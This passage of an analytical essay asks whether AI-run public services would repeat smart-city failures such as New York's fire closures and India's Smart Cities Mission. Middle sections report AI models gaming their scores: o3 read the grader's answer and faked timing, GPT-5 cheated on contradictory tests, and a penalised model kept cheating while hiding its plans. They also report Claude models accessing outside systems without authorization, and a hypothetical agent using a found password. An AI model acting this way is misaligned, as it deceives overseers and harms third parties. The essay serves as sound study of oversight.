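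Deborah and Rodrick Wallace have criticized the models since the 1970s. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017) blame cuts that RAND recommended "in large part" for the fires that consumed much of the South Bronx. Flood (2011) brought a similar story to a wider audience in *The Fires*, whose subtitle includes a computer formula among the things that "burned down New York City".

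The defenders dispute most of this. Wolfe's *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a rebuttal of Flood's book, defends the fire chief John O'Hagan. She argues that RAND supplied measuring tools but "was not in the room when the decisions were made". She also finds that the department moved, rather than closed, five of the twelve backup companies central to Flood's case, four of them by no more than three-quarters of a mile. The two sides also disagree about the number of closings. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, while Wolfe counts 28 disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, excluding special units.

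Wolfe also cites the civilian death toll from fires, which fell from 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, to 245 in 1975, when it had about a fifth fewer. This is fair evidence against the claim that the cuts caused a surge in deaths, but deaths are a poor measure of lost homes. Her other statistic, that deaths *per structural fire* fell slightly, is weaker evidence. The Wallaces argue that the cuts let fires multiply and spread, and more fires would lower deaths per fire even if total deaths stayed the same.

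The closings can't have started the crisis, because alarms had nearly doubled before the first one, but they may have made it worse. The models had some influence, since RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes recent changes to the companies as "based partially" on its analysis. Green and Kolesar agree that the models mattered but write that other considerations, "some overtly political", did too. No one knows how many buildings burned because of the closings.

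The better-supported criticism is that RAND published its check of the proxy after the department had made most of the cuts. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) compared the damage in 115,000 structural fires with how far the first company had traveled, which was the right kind of test.

The same conflict arose again decades later. Thomson mapped more than 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010 alongside six fire companies that the city closed in 2003 and 20 more that it proposed to close in 2011. Twenty-one of those 26 companies were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Thomson wrote the article to argue against the cuts, and a fire officers' union hosts it, but the data came from the fire department's own reporting system.

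### India's Smart Cities Mission

India's government launched its Smart Cities Mission in June 2015. According to the *Introduction* by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, the mission aimed to promote cities that offer core infrastructure, a clean environment and a "decent quality of life" through "smart solutions". It covered 100 cities and closed on March 31, 2025, five years later than first planned.

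The government reported its progress mainly in projects and money. By May 2025, according to Open's *Smart Cities*, cities had completed 7,555 of 8,067 projects, or 94%, and the government had released 99.44% of the allocated funds. Counting finished cities instead of projects gives a much lower completion rate. The magazine Down To Earth reported that in March 2025, when 93% of the projects were complete, only 18 of the 100 cities had finished all of theirs.

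Neither figure measures quality of life. Auditors learned more by visiting finished projects. CAG's *Implementation of Projects and Monitoring* covers seven cities in the state of Karnataka. In one of them, Hubballi-Dharwad, the auditors found that a new hospital block, two markets and 80 small homes for poor families were unused in June 2024, more than a year after completion. These had cost 626 million rupees (about $7.5 million). The state replied that the hospital was operating at full capacity, but the auditors rejected this because the state's photographs showed the older, upgraded block.

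All seven cities had also finished setting up their command centers, the control rooms meant to connect city services. The centers did less than planned because several departments had not linked their systems to them. In Mangaluru, the smart-city company laid new sewers for 94 million rupees, but the sewers could not work properly because a separate program had not built 27 manholes they needed.

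A completion rate can also rise without any more building. If a city has finished 80 of 100 projects and drops the 15 hardest of the remaining 20, it has finished 80 of 85, and its rate rises from 80% to 94%. CAG's *Planning* explains that India's ministry allowed cities a one-time revision of their project lists in 2018, although the original guidelines had no provision for one, and that cities dropped approved projects. *Is Chennai's Smart City Mission Accomplished?* (Sudheesh, 2026) reports that the auditor's criticism in Tamil Nadu comes largely from a mismatch between what the government approved and what Chennai built. Cities may have had good reasons for the changes, such as a site they couldn't get, but readers can't tell from the final percentage whether a city finished a hard project or dropped it.

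Srinagar, in Kashmir, had completed 157 of its 161 Smart City projects, or 98%, by the end of March 2026. On July 20 an hour of rain flooded the city, including the government secretariat. Ibrahim (2026), in *Srinagar’s Smart City project is 98% done*, notes that the mission's guidelines list storm-water management among the basics. Yet when a member of parliament asked whether Srinagar's program had included any such work, the government named none in its reply. The flood alone doesn't prove that the program failed, since very heavy rain can overwhelm decent drains, and Ibrahim accepts that some of what the program built works. But it does show that completing 98% of the projects is little evidence that the streets will stay dry.

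Completion counts also leave out what happens after a project opens, so a command center that closes next year for lack of money will still count as completed. In July 2026, 16 months after central funding ended, Hindustan Times' *Smart City Mission funds likely to run out by September* described the command centers as under severe strain.

Counting projects has some merit, because an official in Delhi can check whether a contractor has finished a road, while quality of life changes slowly and for many reasons. Auditors also look for problems, so their findings aren't a representative sample. The unused buildings in Hubballi-Dharwad represent about 7% of the value of that city's smart-city contracts, and much of the rest may be working as intended. The mistake was to use completion as the main evidence of success. Columbus's estimate of its economic gain had a similar flaw, because it rose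 with spending whether or not anyone used the kiosks.

### Korea's quantitative targets

South Korea spent about $101 million on its National Strategic Smart City Program from 2018 to 2022. Its 13 projects, with pilots in Daegu and Siheung, covered areas such as parking, dust sensors and care for elderly people living alone. *Navigating the Path to Smart and Sustainable Cities* (2025) concluded that the program had no tool for evaluating its outcomes and focused more on quantitative goals than on the quality of its services.

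In 2021, before the program ended, the researchers interviewed 17 people from the organizations running the projects. Insiders' admissions of weakness are some evidence, but interviews with developers can't show how well the services worked for residents.

The study also has a version of the problem it describes. It checked the 13 projects against 91 United Nations indicators for smart cities and reported that eight projects matched 13 of the indicators. But its discussion section states that 55 core and 36 advanced indicators "have been equally satisfied", which would be all 91. Even the lower count partly reflects what projects intended rather than achieved. The researchers credited a disaster-response project with addressing emergency response times, although they conceded that it had not yet been shown to reduce them. Songdo's reported gains also mixed results "achieved or intended".

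The trouble in Korea was the choice of measure, not measurement itself. It is useful to know how long an ambulance takes to reach an elderly person who has fallen, but a count of systems developed is easier to deliver on schedule.

### Why stronger optimization can widen the gap

Officials in these cases pursued their measures slowly, with limited staff and many distractions. An AI system could pursue a measure much harder. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a system does this with a measure that leaves something out.

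In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of these attributes and never changes it. The machine then keeps improving its score on that objective. They prove that if this process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective mentions.

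Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only the first two. The example starts with high diversity and well-being. The table uses illustrative starting values, with zero as the lowest level for each attribute.

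| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting point. A weak optimizer that stopped halfway would be a real success, but its record would be poor evidence about a stronger system with the same objective. This matters for any argument that extrapolates from today's municipal software to far more capable systems.

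A second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, roughly, endless gains in some attributes can't make up for endless losses in another, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Real services usually limit how far an attribute can fall. For example, a signal controller has to give pedestrians a minimum green time, so it can't make them wait forever. The proof also assumes that nobody intervenes, so the theorem is a warning about objectives that people set once and leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do much better in the model by updating the objective as conditions change, or by using an objective that takes the whole state of the world into account.

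### AI models that game their scores

People used to do nearly all the gaming of public targets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against an imperfect score. It says these models were probably not powerful enough to manipulate the score deliberately, but later models might be.

By 2025 some AI models were gaming the measures used to score them. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared very fast. It gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on another. METR suggested that this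 was because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. A government that lets an AI agent evaluate its own results, as the UAE's April announcement proposed, would give the agent at least that much access to how it is scored.

Later in 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini designed a cleaner test, *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks and altered the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant the model had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version.

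These were coding exercises with automatic scoring, and nobody was harmed when a model cheated, so the percentages don't carry over to clinic waiting lists. Newer models may also behave differently. But a system scored on average waiting time could also game its measure, for example by making the referral form so long that fewer patients get onto the list.

### Whether a model can infer the goal

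The best reply to this is that a capable model doesn't need a perfect measure. A traffic controller from the 1970s had only the counts from its coils. A modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it can take into account that pedestrians dislike waiting. Asked to reduce delay at a junction, it might well produce a warning that the dashboard leaves out people on foot. A human engineer who gets a badly worded instruction does the same, and doesn't need a complete list of human values first.

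METR's results partly support this reply. When METR asked o3 whether its way of cheating matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times, so it had understood the goal. *ImpossibleBench* also found that cheating depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. On the simpler tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test cut its cheating from a large majority of attempts to about 1%.

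The same experiments are also the best evidence against the reply. o3 could identify what the user wanted but gamed the score anyway, and on one of METR's tasks, instructions not to cheat barely reduced the cheating. Understanding a goal is a separate ability from pursuing it, and training that rewards high scores may improve the first without ensuring the second. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more often.

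Punishing visible cheating may not fix this. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported an experiment in which they penalized a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it. When ambulance managers alter their records, an inspector can check them against the original calls. A city would need a similar source of evidence that its AI system can't edit.

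Even a model that optimized for the goal itself would need a value for the weight *w* at the junction. It could estimate the number of people per car very accurately, but if it inferred *w* from residents' letters, and drivers write more letters than pedestrians do, the estimate would mostly reflect drivers' views. The model would be useful if it showed the council that the dashboard leaves out 600 people an hour and let the council decide how much their time should count. If it chose the weight and retimed the lights without the council, it would be setting the objective itself.

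## Whether more capable AI would avoid the same failures

An AI model that notices the pedestrians missing from a dashboard avoids a mistake that cities made with older software. Better models might avoid other mistakes too, so anyone who cites failed smart cities against AI-run government has to explain why greater capability wouldn't help. The full argument has four premises:

1. Smart-city projects delivered much less than their backers promised.
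2. Unmet needs, lack of consent, dependence on suppliers and fixation on metrics contributed to this, so money and bad luck don't explain all of it.
3. A government that let AI manage its services would face the same four causes.
4. More capable AI would not remove them.

If all four are true, such a government should expect disappointing results. But the argument fails if any one of them is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives the first premise a 90% chance of being true, and gives each later premise an 80% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is

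0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46

This observer finds each premise likely but should still consider the whole argument slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Even if the argument is wrong, AI management could disappoint for the same reasons that large projects of every kind do.

### The first three premises

Most of the evidence people know for the first premise comes from famous cases, which are a biased sample. Surtrac shortened journeys in Pittsburgh, and most studies of China's pilot cities report gains. The premise holds up well for cities built from scratch and for broad programs like those in Columbus and India, but not for smart-city technology as a whole. A skeptic can accept that restriction because the UAE's federal plan is also broad, at least if its agencies come to depend on one another's systems.

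Money is the main alternative explanation to the second premise. The 2008 financial crisis hurt Masdar City and Songdo, and The Line's costs would probably have stopped it however good its software was. Each of the four causes still has at least one well-documented case: the shuttle in Columbus, the waterfront plan in Toronto, the first streetlight cameras in San Diego and the unused hospital block in Karnataka. These cases support the premise, which requires only that the causes contributed. They don't show how much each cause contributed, and hardly any project suffered from all four.

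The third premise is too sweeping. Abu Dhabi's AutoGov renews car registrations that owners legally need and have asked it to renew, so unmet needs and lack of consent are hardly a problem. Dependence on the supplier and the choice of what to measure still are. All four causes of failure apply when a government uses AI to plan new services, especially if it combines medical records with travel data.

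The smart-city record offers the least evidence for the fourth premise, because the best-known projects predate today's commercial AI. More capable AI could be worth having without removing every cause of failure. Suppose each of the four causes independently ruins 15% of projects. Then 52% of projects (0.85^4) would escape all four. If better AI eliminated two of the causes, 72% would escape the other two. How many it could eliminate depends on how far the causes stem from ignorance, and critics of central planning have argued for eighty years that some kinds of ignorance can't be remedied.

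### What a central office can't know

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamer is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle. Only the people who come across such facts know them, and the facts soon go out of date. Statistics leave them out because compiling a total means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

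For example, a transit agency's records might show that 210 passengers use a bus stop each day. The driver knows that 60 of them are patients from a dialysis clinic who can't climb the hill to the next stop. If the agency merges the two stops to save time, its figures will still show 210 people within a short walk of a bus.

Hayek concluded that decisions of this kind belong with the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and in a market he can learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why. Most public services have no such price. Drivers don't bid for green lights, and a hospital can't learn from a price that another has run out of beds. Hayek therefore gives cities a good reason to rely on people on the spot but no method of coordinating them. A central system may be the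 best method available.

In his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott found that governments simplify what they govern until they can count it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) retells the book's opening example, the "scientific forestry" of eighteenth-century Prussia. Officials cleared mixed forests and planted Norway spruce in an even grid, because spruce yielded the most timber and a grid was easy to count and fell. The first crop did well. Later ones grew poorly, largely because the foresters, whose tables recorded timber but not soil, had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

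Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill that such tables omit. Angry Bear's *Book Review and Analysis* (2025) describes it as local knowledge that is "more experienced than explained". A crossing guard who can tell which drivers won't stop has this skill but might be unable to write down how she does it.

Hayek's planners fail because they lack information, but Scott's, as Levy (2010) points out, reshape society to make it easier to know, and they often learn as much as they need for their purposes. Official names are one result. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott explains that local names suit people who know a place, while official names have to guide a stranger. People in Guilford, Connecticut, call one road the Durham Road because it leads to Durham, and people in Durham call it the Guilford Road. The state calls it Route 77, which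 is more useful to an ambulance driver from elsewhere.

A city could similarly change how residents behave to suit an AI system, for instance by making them report every problem on a form with twelve categories. The system would then seem to understand residents well, but only because they had learned to describe their problems using those categories.

Scott didn't think states governed better when they knew less. In a passage quoted in Eliason's notes on *Seeing Like a State*, he writes that premodern states knew so little about their subjects that their interventions were "often crude and self-defeating". He thought the worst disasters happened when simplification was combined with great faith in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. Residents of Toronto and San Diego were able to resist and did, so those two failures are poor evidence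 about what would happen under a government whose citizens can't.

### Whether AI can collect local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn much local knowledge into data that a central office can copy, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers. It also lets that office process far more information than any group of people could.

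Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as those of a café chain. As long as only the manager can know the neighborhood's tastes, it is best for her to own the café, because she then profits from learning more about them. Once AI can copy that knowledge, headquarters can own everything and coordinate the sites. If there are *N* similar sites and headquarters can process information from *K* of them, central ownership is sure to produce more value when

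λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the sites together, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could produce without headquarters.

More processing capacity makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose a chain has 20 cafés, with illustrative values of λ = 1.5 and α = 0.2. If headquarters can process five cafés, the right-hand side is 4.9 and the condition fails. If AI lets headquarters process all 20, the right-hand side falls to 1.2 and the condition holds. Central ownership is certain to be better when the condition holds, but it might also be better when the condition fails.

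Some retail chains centralized their decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, store managers at Mrs. Fields Cookies followed a computer system's instructions on when to bake, which cookies to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers eventually decided what each store would stock. A head office can use local data well when it has a simple goal like profit and unhappy customers can shop elsewhere, but a city deciding where to put a clinic has neither advantage.

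Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge exceptions. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, some people have unusual preferences, and a distant controller may react too slowly. The law may require a human decision, or people may want a human judge. The economists expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. That is plausible for rare situations, but people could still reasonably want a human judge even if the software improves.

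Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also pass knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Headquarters has its own unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and a local owner who gets it from AI may no longer need headquarters. Goldfarb also expects access to powerful AI to spread widely, and he doubts that a model of one organization supports conclusions about planned economies. In a city, a residents' group could use AI to check the transport department's traffic model and draft a rival plan, work that once required a consulting firm.

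Both effects could happen at once. AI could spread expertise while the power to act stayed in one control room, so the residents' group might have the better plan and still be unable to change any of the lights. A reader commenting at the Cosmos Institute makes a related point, that arguments against total central planning don't rule out a society far more centralized than today's.

AI may also need less of the simplification that Scott described. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade treat bureaucracy and machine learning as similar because both sort people into categories and act on the result. Janeway (2023) draws on their work to contrast older bureaucracies, which standardized people, with algorithms, which can treat each person differently. A modern forester could track every tree, and a language model can learn that the Durham Road and Route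 77 are the same road. Individual treatment isn't always good, however. A welfare office could give every household its own fraud score and still not record that one household missed a deadline because of a funeral.

Copying knowledge can also stop people from producing more of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization may weaken the incentive to invest in skills. If a city records everything the crossing guard does, trains a system on it, and dismisses her, the system will be based on what she knew about this year's drivers. When the school opens a new gate, nobody will be there to learn what has changed, and the city will have to find out from its cameras or from complaints.

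Hayek's argument that central planners lack the facts they need is still much weaker than it was in 1945, because AI can collect many of the details that statistics used to leave out and will probably collect more.

### Decisions that better information doesn't settle

In the same essay, Hayek described the economic problem as using resources well for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". An AI system can learn a lot about one person's priorities by asking. But public services often involve choosing between one person's priorities and another's, and even complete knowledge of both doesn't settle that choice. Each of the four causes of failure is partly a lack of information or skill and partly a question of who may decide.

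| Cause | What better information or skill could fix | What someone needs authority to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmet needs | Finding out why people avoid the bus or miss appointments | Whose need comes first when money runs short |
| Lack of consent | Removing faces from footage and catching improper searches | Whether to allow a camera that records everyone |
| Dependence on suppliers | Converting data, rewriting software and comparing offers | Who owns the records, and who may end the contract |
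| Metric fixation | Noticing what a measure omits, or that someone has gamed it | How much a pedestrian's time should count |

AI could probably help most with dependence on suppliers, because much of the cost of leaving one is technical work. It can help least with consent, because a city needs people's permission to film them however accurate its cameras are. Unmet needs and metric fixation fall in between. AI could have prevented some of Columbus's mistakes by interviewing residents, but it couldn't have settled whether Linden or another neighborhood should get the money.

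Accuracy can be a good reason to grant authority. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates partly because they expect specialists to do it better than politicians. But the legislature grants that power, usually along with a goal such as low inflation, and can take it back. An economist who forecasts inflation better than the bank doesn't gain the right to set rates. Similarly, a council could reasonably let a very accurate system run its bus network, but the system would have no authority to do so until the council granted it.

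Even a model that could predict what the council would decide after a full debate would not make the debate unnecessary. If the model were right about 99% of 5,000 decisions a year, auditors could estimate that rate from a sample, but they couldn't find all 50 errors unless the council decided all 5,000 questions itself. Debates also change minds, partly because councilors have to face the people who will lose from a decision. If voters disliked what the model predicted, they would have nobody to vote out.

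Mushkani proposes tying AI systems to public judgment through the legal test of what a "reasonable person" would do. Residents would deliberate for several months about standards for the city, and a separate program would then check the AI system's plans against those standards, bylaws and court precedents. If a flood-response system proposed sending traffic through poor neighborhoods, the checker would flag the unequal burden and make the system revise its plan. Residents' deliberations are a better source of standards than an engineer's guess. But the checker's score is another proxy, and a strong optimizer might find plans that score well without being fair. Somebody also still has to decide how unequal a burden is acceptable. Mushkani calls the design exploratory and reports no test of it.

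### What agents can do that sensor platforms couldn't

An AI agent can carry out many more of the steps between noticing a problem and fixing it than a sensor platform can. If a sensor in a storm drain reports high water after light rain, a sensor platform can show a red dot on a map. An agent can also read a shopkeeper's complaint from last week about builders washing cement into the gutter, find the permit for that address, request an inspection and schedule the drain crew's visit earlier. If other drains show the same pattern, it can write a program that checks new building permits against drain readings. Ten years ago, those steps would have taken several employees and a programmer.

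This is a serious problem for simple extrapolation from smart cities, because some of them failed at exactly these steps. In Mangaluru, an agent with access to both the sewer and manhole plans might well have noticed that the manholes were missing, although it couldn't have built them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, still expect the effects to arrive slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications, and adopting them, and they think adoption takes decades because organizations have to change how they work. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to adapt a system to each organization separately. A city would therefore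 face Hayek's problem even within a single office.

Epic, a health-software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating the doctor's own diagnosis. A city that tests an AI system on old permit files could make the same mistake if the files include notes that an inspector added after the decision.

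AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that adoption will take decades. The UAE's plan gives some support to both sides. It aims for adoption across half of the national government within two years, but the first agents the government launched mostly assist its staff.

### When a system works too well to remove

An unfinished city harms relatively few people. Investors lose money, and the people the builders displaced have suffered for nothing, but nobody depends on unbuilt towers the way people come to depend on a working system.

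Suppose a city has 400 clerks who each process five permit applications a week, or 2,000 in total. It brings in a faster and more accurate AI system and, over ten years, reduces its staff to 20. The council then concludes that the system treats small builders unfairly and considers switching it off. The remaining clerks could handle only 100 applications a week. If the city hired and trained ten more clerks each week, it would need 38 weeks to get back to 400, and by then the backlog would be about 37,000 applications, more than four months' work for the full staff. The council would probably keep the system. Changing suppliers wouldn't solve this problem, because the city depends on automation itself rather than on one company.

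*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can also question or refuse orders. If AI does most of the work and produces most of the tax revenue, governments will have less reason to keep people content.

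The services might be excellent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient administration. Its citizens still vote, but politicians rely on AI for advice and to draft and carry out laws, so their votes change little. Protest also loses force as the state depends less on people's cooperation and gets better at predicting unrest.

Part of their historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and are often less accountable to them. Norway is an exception: it grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. If that is the reason, a country that builds strong checks on its government before automating it may be able to keep them.

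*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Interruptions give people a chance to change course. Smart cities had many, including a financial crisis and a pandemic, and a scandal over police misuse helped persuade San Diego's council to remove its cameras. But San Diego's police could still do their jobs without the cameras. If the permit office could no longer work without AI, the council would be far less able to act after a scandal there, even with just as good a reason.

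Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about keeping control. They favor audits, automatic shutoffs, tight limits on what each system can access, and actions that people can reverse. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either cancel most of the benefit or approve everything without checking it. They also expect organizations to keep important decisions from a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

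This is a convincing answer to the fear that an erratic system would quickly take over a city's services. It is less convincing about a system that passes every test, because good performance leads the city to let its clerks go. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that market pressure and regulation have worked less well for social media than for transport, partly because harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm. A gradual loss of political influence would be at least as hard to trace.

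Canceled projects don't show how likely a city is to lose the ability to stop using a successful AI system. By a common statistical rule, if something has never happened in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If 100 cities had run most of their services with AI for twenty years and all had kept the ability to stop, the risk over such a period would probably be below 3%. No city has run its services this way for that long, so the rule sets no limit. The canceled systems also never succeeded, so their cancellation provides almost no evidence about whether successful ones are easy or hard to remove.

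Adaptive traffic lights are the closest thing to a long-running success among smart city projects, and cities can still switch them off and return to the old timings. If AI replaces the clerks in a permit office, the city has no earlier system to return to once they are gone.

### Agents that overstep their instructions

Smart-city equipment usually failed by doing too little, like the kiosks in Columbus that hardly anyone used to plan a trip, but AI agents can also fail by taking unauthorized actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

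In July, Anthropic described the incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. They did not pursue goals of their own or hide what they had done, and some tried to stop. Newer models misbehaved less often in a simulated re-creation, but still at rates that concerned the company. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has arranged an independent investigation by METR.

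The configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

These were all cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, so they can't show how often an agent in a permit office would misbehave. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents weaken the expectation that organizations will discover bad behavior in low-stakes work first, because Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed how severe the problem was.

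A city's AI agent could overstep while doing something helpful. Suppose clinic staff ask it to fill a gap in a patient's vaccination record, and it finds a nurse's password in an old message. It might use the password to log in to a hospital's system and copy the missing entry, reasoning that the staff would want the job done. The record would be complete and correct, but the agent would have accessed the hospital's system without authorization. An adaptive traffic light can't overstep this way because a separate controller enforces its limits, whereas a limit that exists only in an agent's instructions depends on how the agent interprets them.

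## What an AI proposal should have to show

Before a council grants an AI agent any authority, it can demand evidence of how the agent will interpret its limits in daily use and whether residents will want the service. A supplier's demonstration can't establish either. The failures in Columbus, Toronto, San Diego and India suggest five tests, and a proposal should have to pass all of them.

| Test | What passes | What fails |
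| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Records or a trial showing that people have the problem and use the remedy | A survey in which residents like the idea |
| Authorization | A public vote on the purpose and the data, by a body that voters can remove | Approval by a department or an unelected partner |
| Objective | A stated measure, with a published list of what it leaves out | A promise to "improve service quality" |
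| Exit | A recent rehearsal in which staff ran the service without the system | A contract clause that nobody has tried |
| Authority | A level low enough that people can catch or undo the errors that matter | Automatic action where an error does lasting harm |

These tests are based on known failures, so naturally they would have caught those failures. Nobody has checked how well they predict new ones.

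The need test works differently when people can't refuse a service. Drivers obey a traffic signal whether or not it helps them, so a proposal to retime it has to show long delays in the existing records. For the exit test, a permit office could switch its system off for one week and see whether staff can handle the applications, but it would have to pay every year to keep enough trained staff to try.

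A list of what the objective omits is most useful when it limits what the system may do. If the objective leaves out pedestrians, the council can forbid the system from shortening their green time. Mushkani set such a limit by ruling out the use of Montréal's street ratings for enforcement or decisions about individuals.

For the last test, suppose a system makes a wrong decision with probability *e*, each error costs someone *L*, and a human reviewer who costs *c* per decision catches a share *s* of the errors. Reviewing every decision is worth the money when

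*e* × *s* × *L* > *c*

If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer catches half the errors and each review costs €20, review is worth its cost only when *L*, the loss from an error, exceeds €2,000. A family can easily lose that much in two or three months if its welfare claim is wrongly refused. A traffic signal with a 90-second cycle requires 960 decisions a day, and a bad one delays a few drivers by a minute each, so reviewing them all would cost far more than it saved.

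The formula's main weakness is that it treats every loss as money, when some losses can't be undone by repaying people years later. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that after the Dutch government wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, some families were evicted because they could no longer pay the rent, and some couples divorced.

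### Traffic lights and welfare claims

The same five tests make very different demands on a proposal to retime traffic lights and a proposal to decide welfare claims.

| Test | Retiming traffic lights | Deciding welfare claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Measured delay at the junctions | Evidence that claimants wait too long or get wrong decisions |
| Authorization | One vote for the whole program | A law or vote that lets software decide claims and names the data it may use |
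| Omissions | Pedestrians, and the number of people in each vehicle | People who never apply, and the strain of an investigation |
| Exit | Engineers reload the old timings | Caseworkers keep their skills and have complete files |
| Authority | Level four, with fixed minimum green times | Level two for refusals, possibly level four for simple approvals |

Boston's use of Google's Green Light comes close to meeting this standard. The city measured a 20% cut in unnecessary stops, though without a comparison group. The project should be judged by that figure rather than the 30% that Google called possible. City engineers approve each change, which is more supervision than the stakes require.

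Welfare claims are harder, even when the software only approves them. If it approves a claim by mistake and the city later demands the money back, a poor household ends up in debt. The city could reduce that harm by bearing the loss when the mistake was its own.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model selected welfare applications for investigation, while officials still decided who got benefits. The city began designing it in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations. The childcare scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, became public that same year.

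Caseworkers already sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and find more of the real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The safeguards were unusually thorough. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, using a method that lets staff see how much each one contributed. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can reveal ethnicity. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city listed assessments of data protection and human rights, training against trusting the software too much, and three steps of human review after each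 flag.

In March 2022, a 15-member Participation Council of benefit recipients and advocates still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone's data was disproportionate. The designers removed some variables in response but carried on. The elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, and one member said the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

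### Four ways to measure the same bias

The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on about a year of recent applications. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
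| --- | --- | --- |
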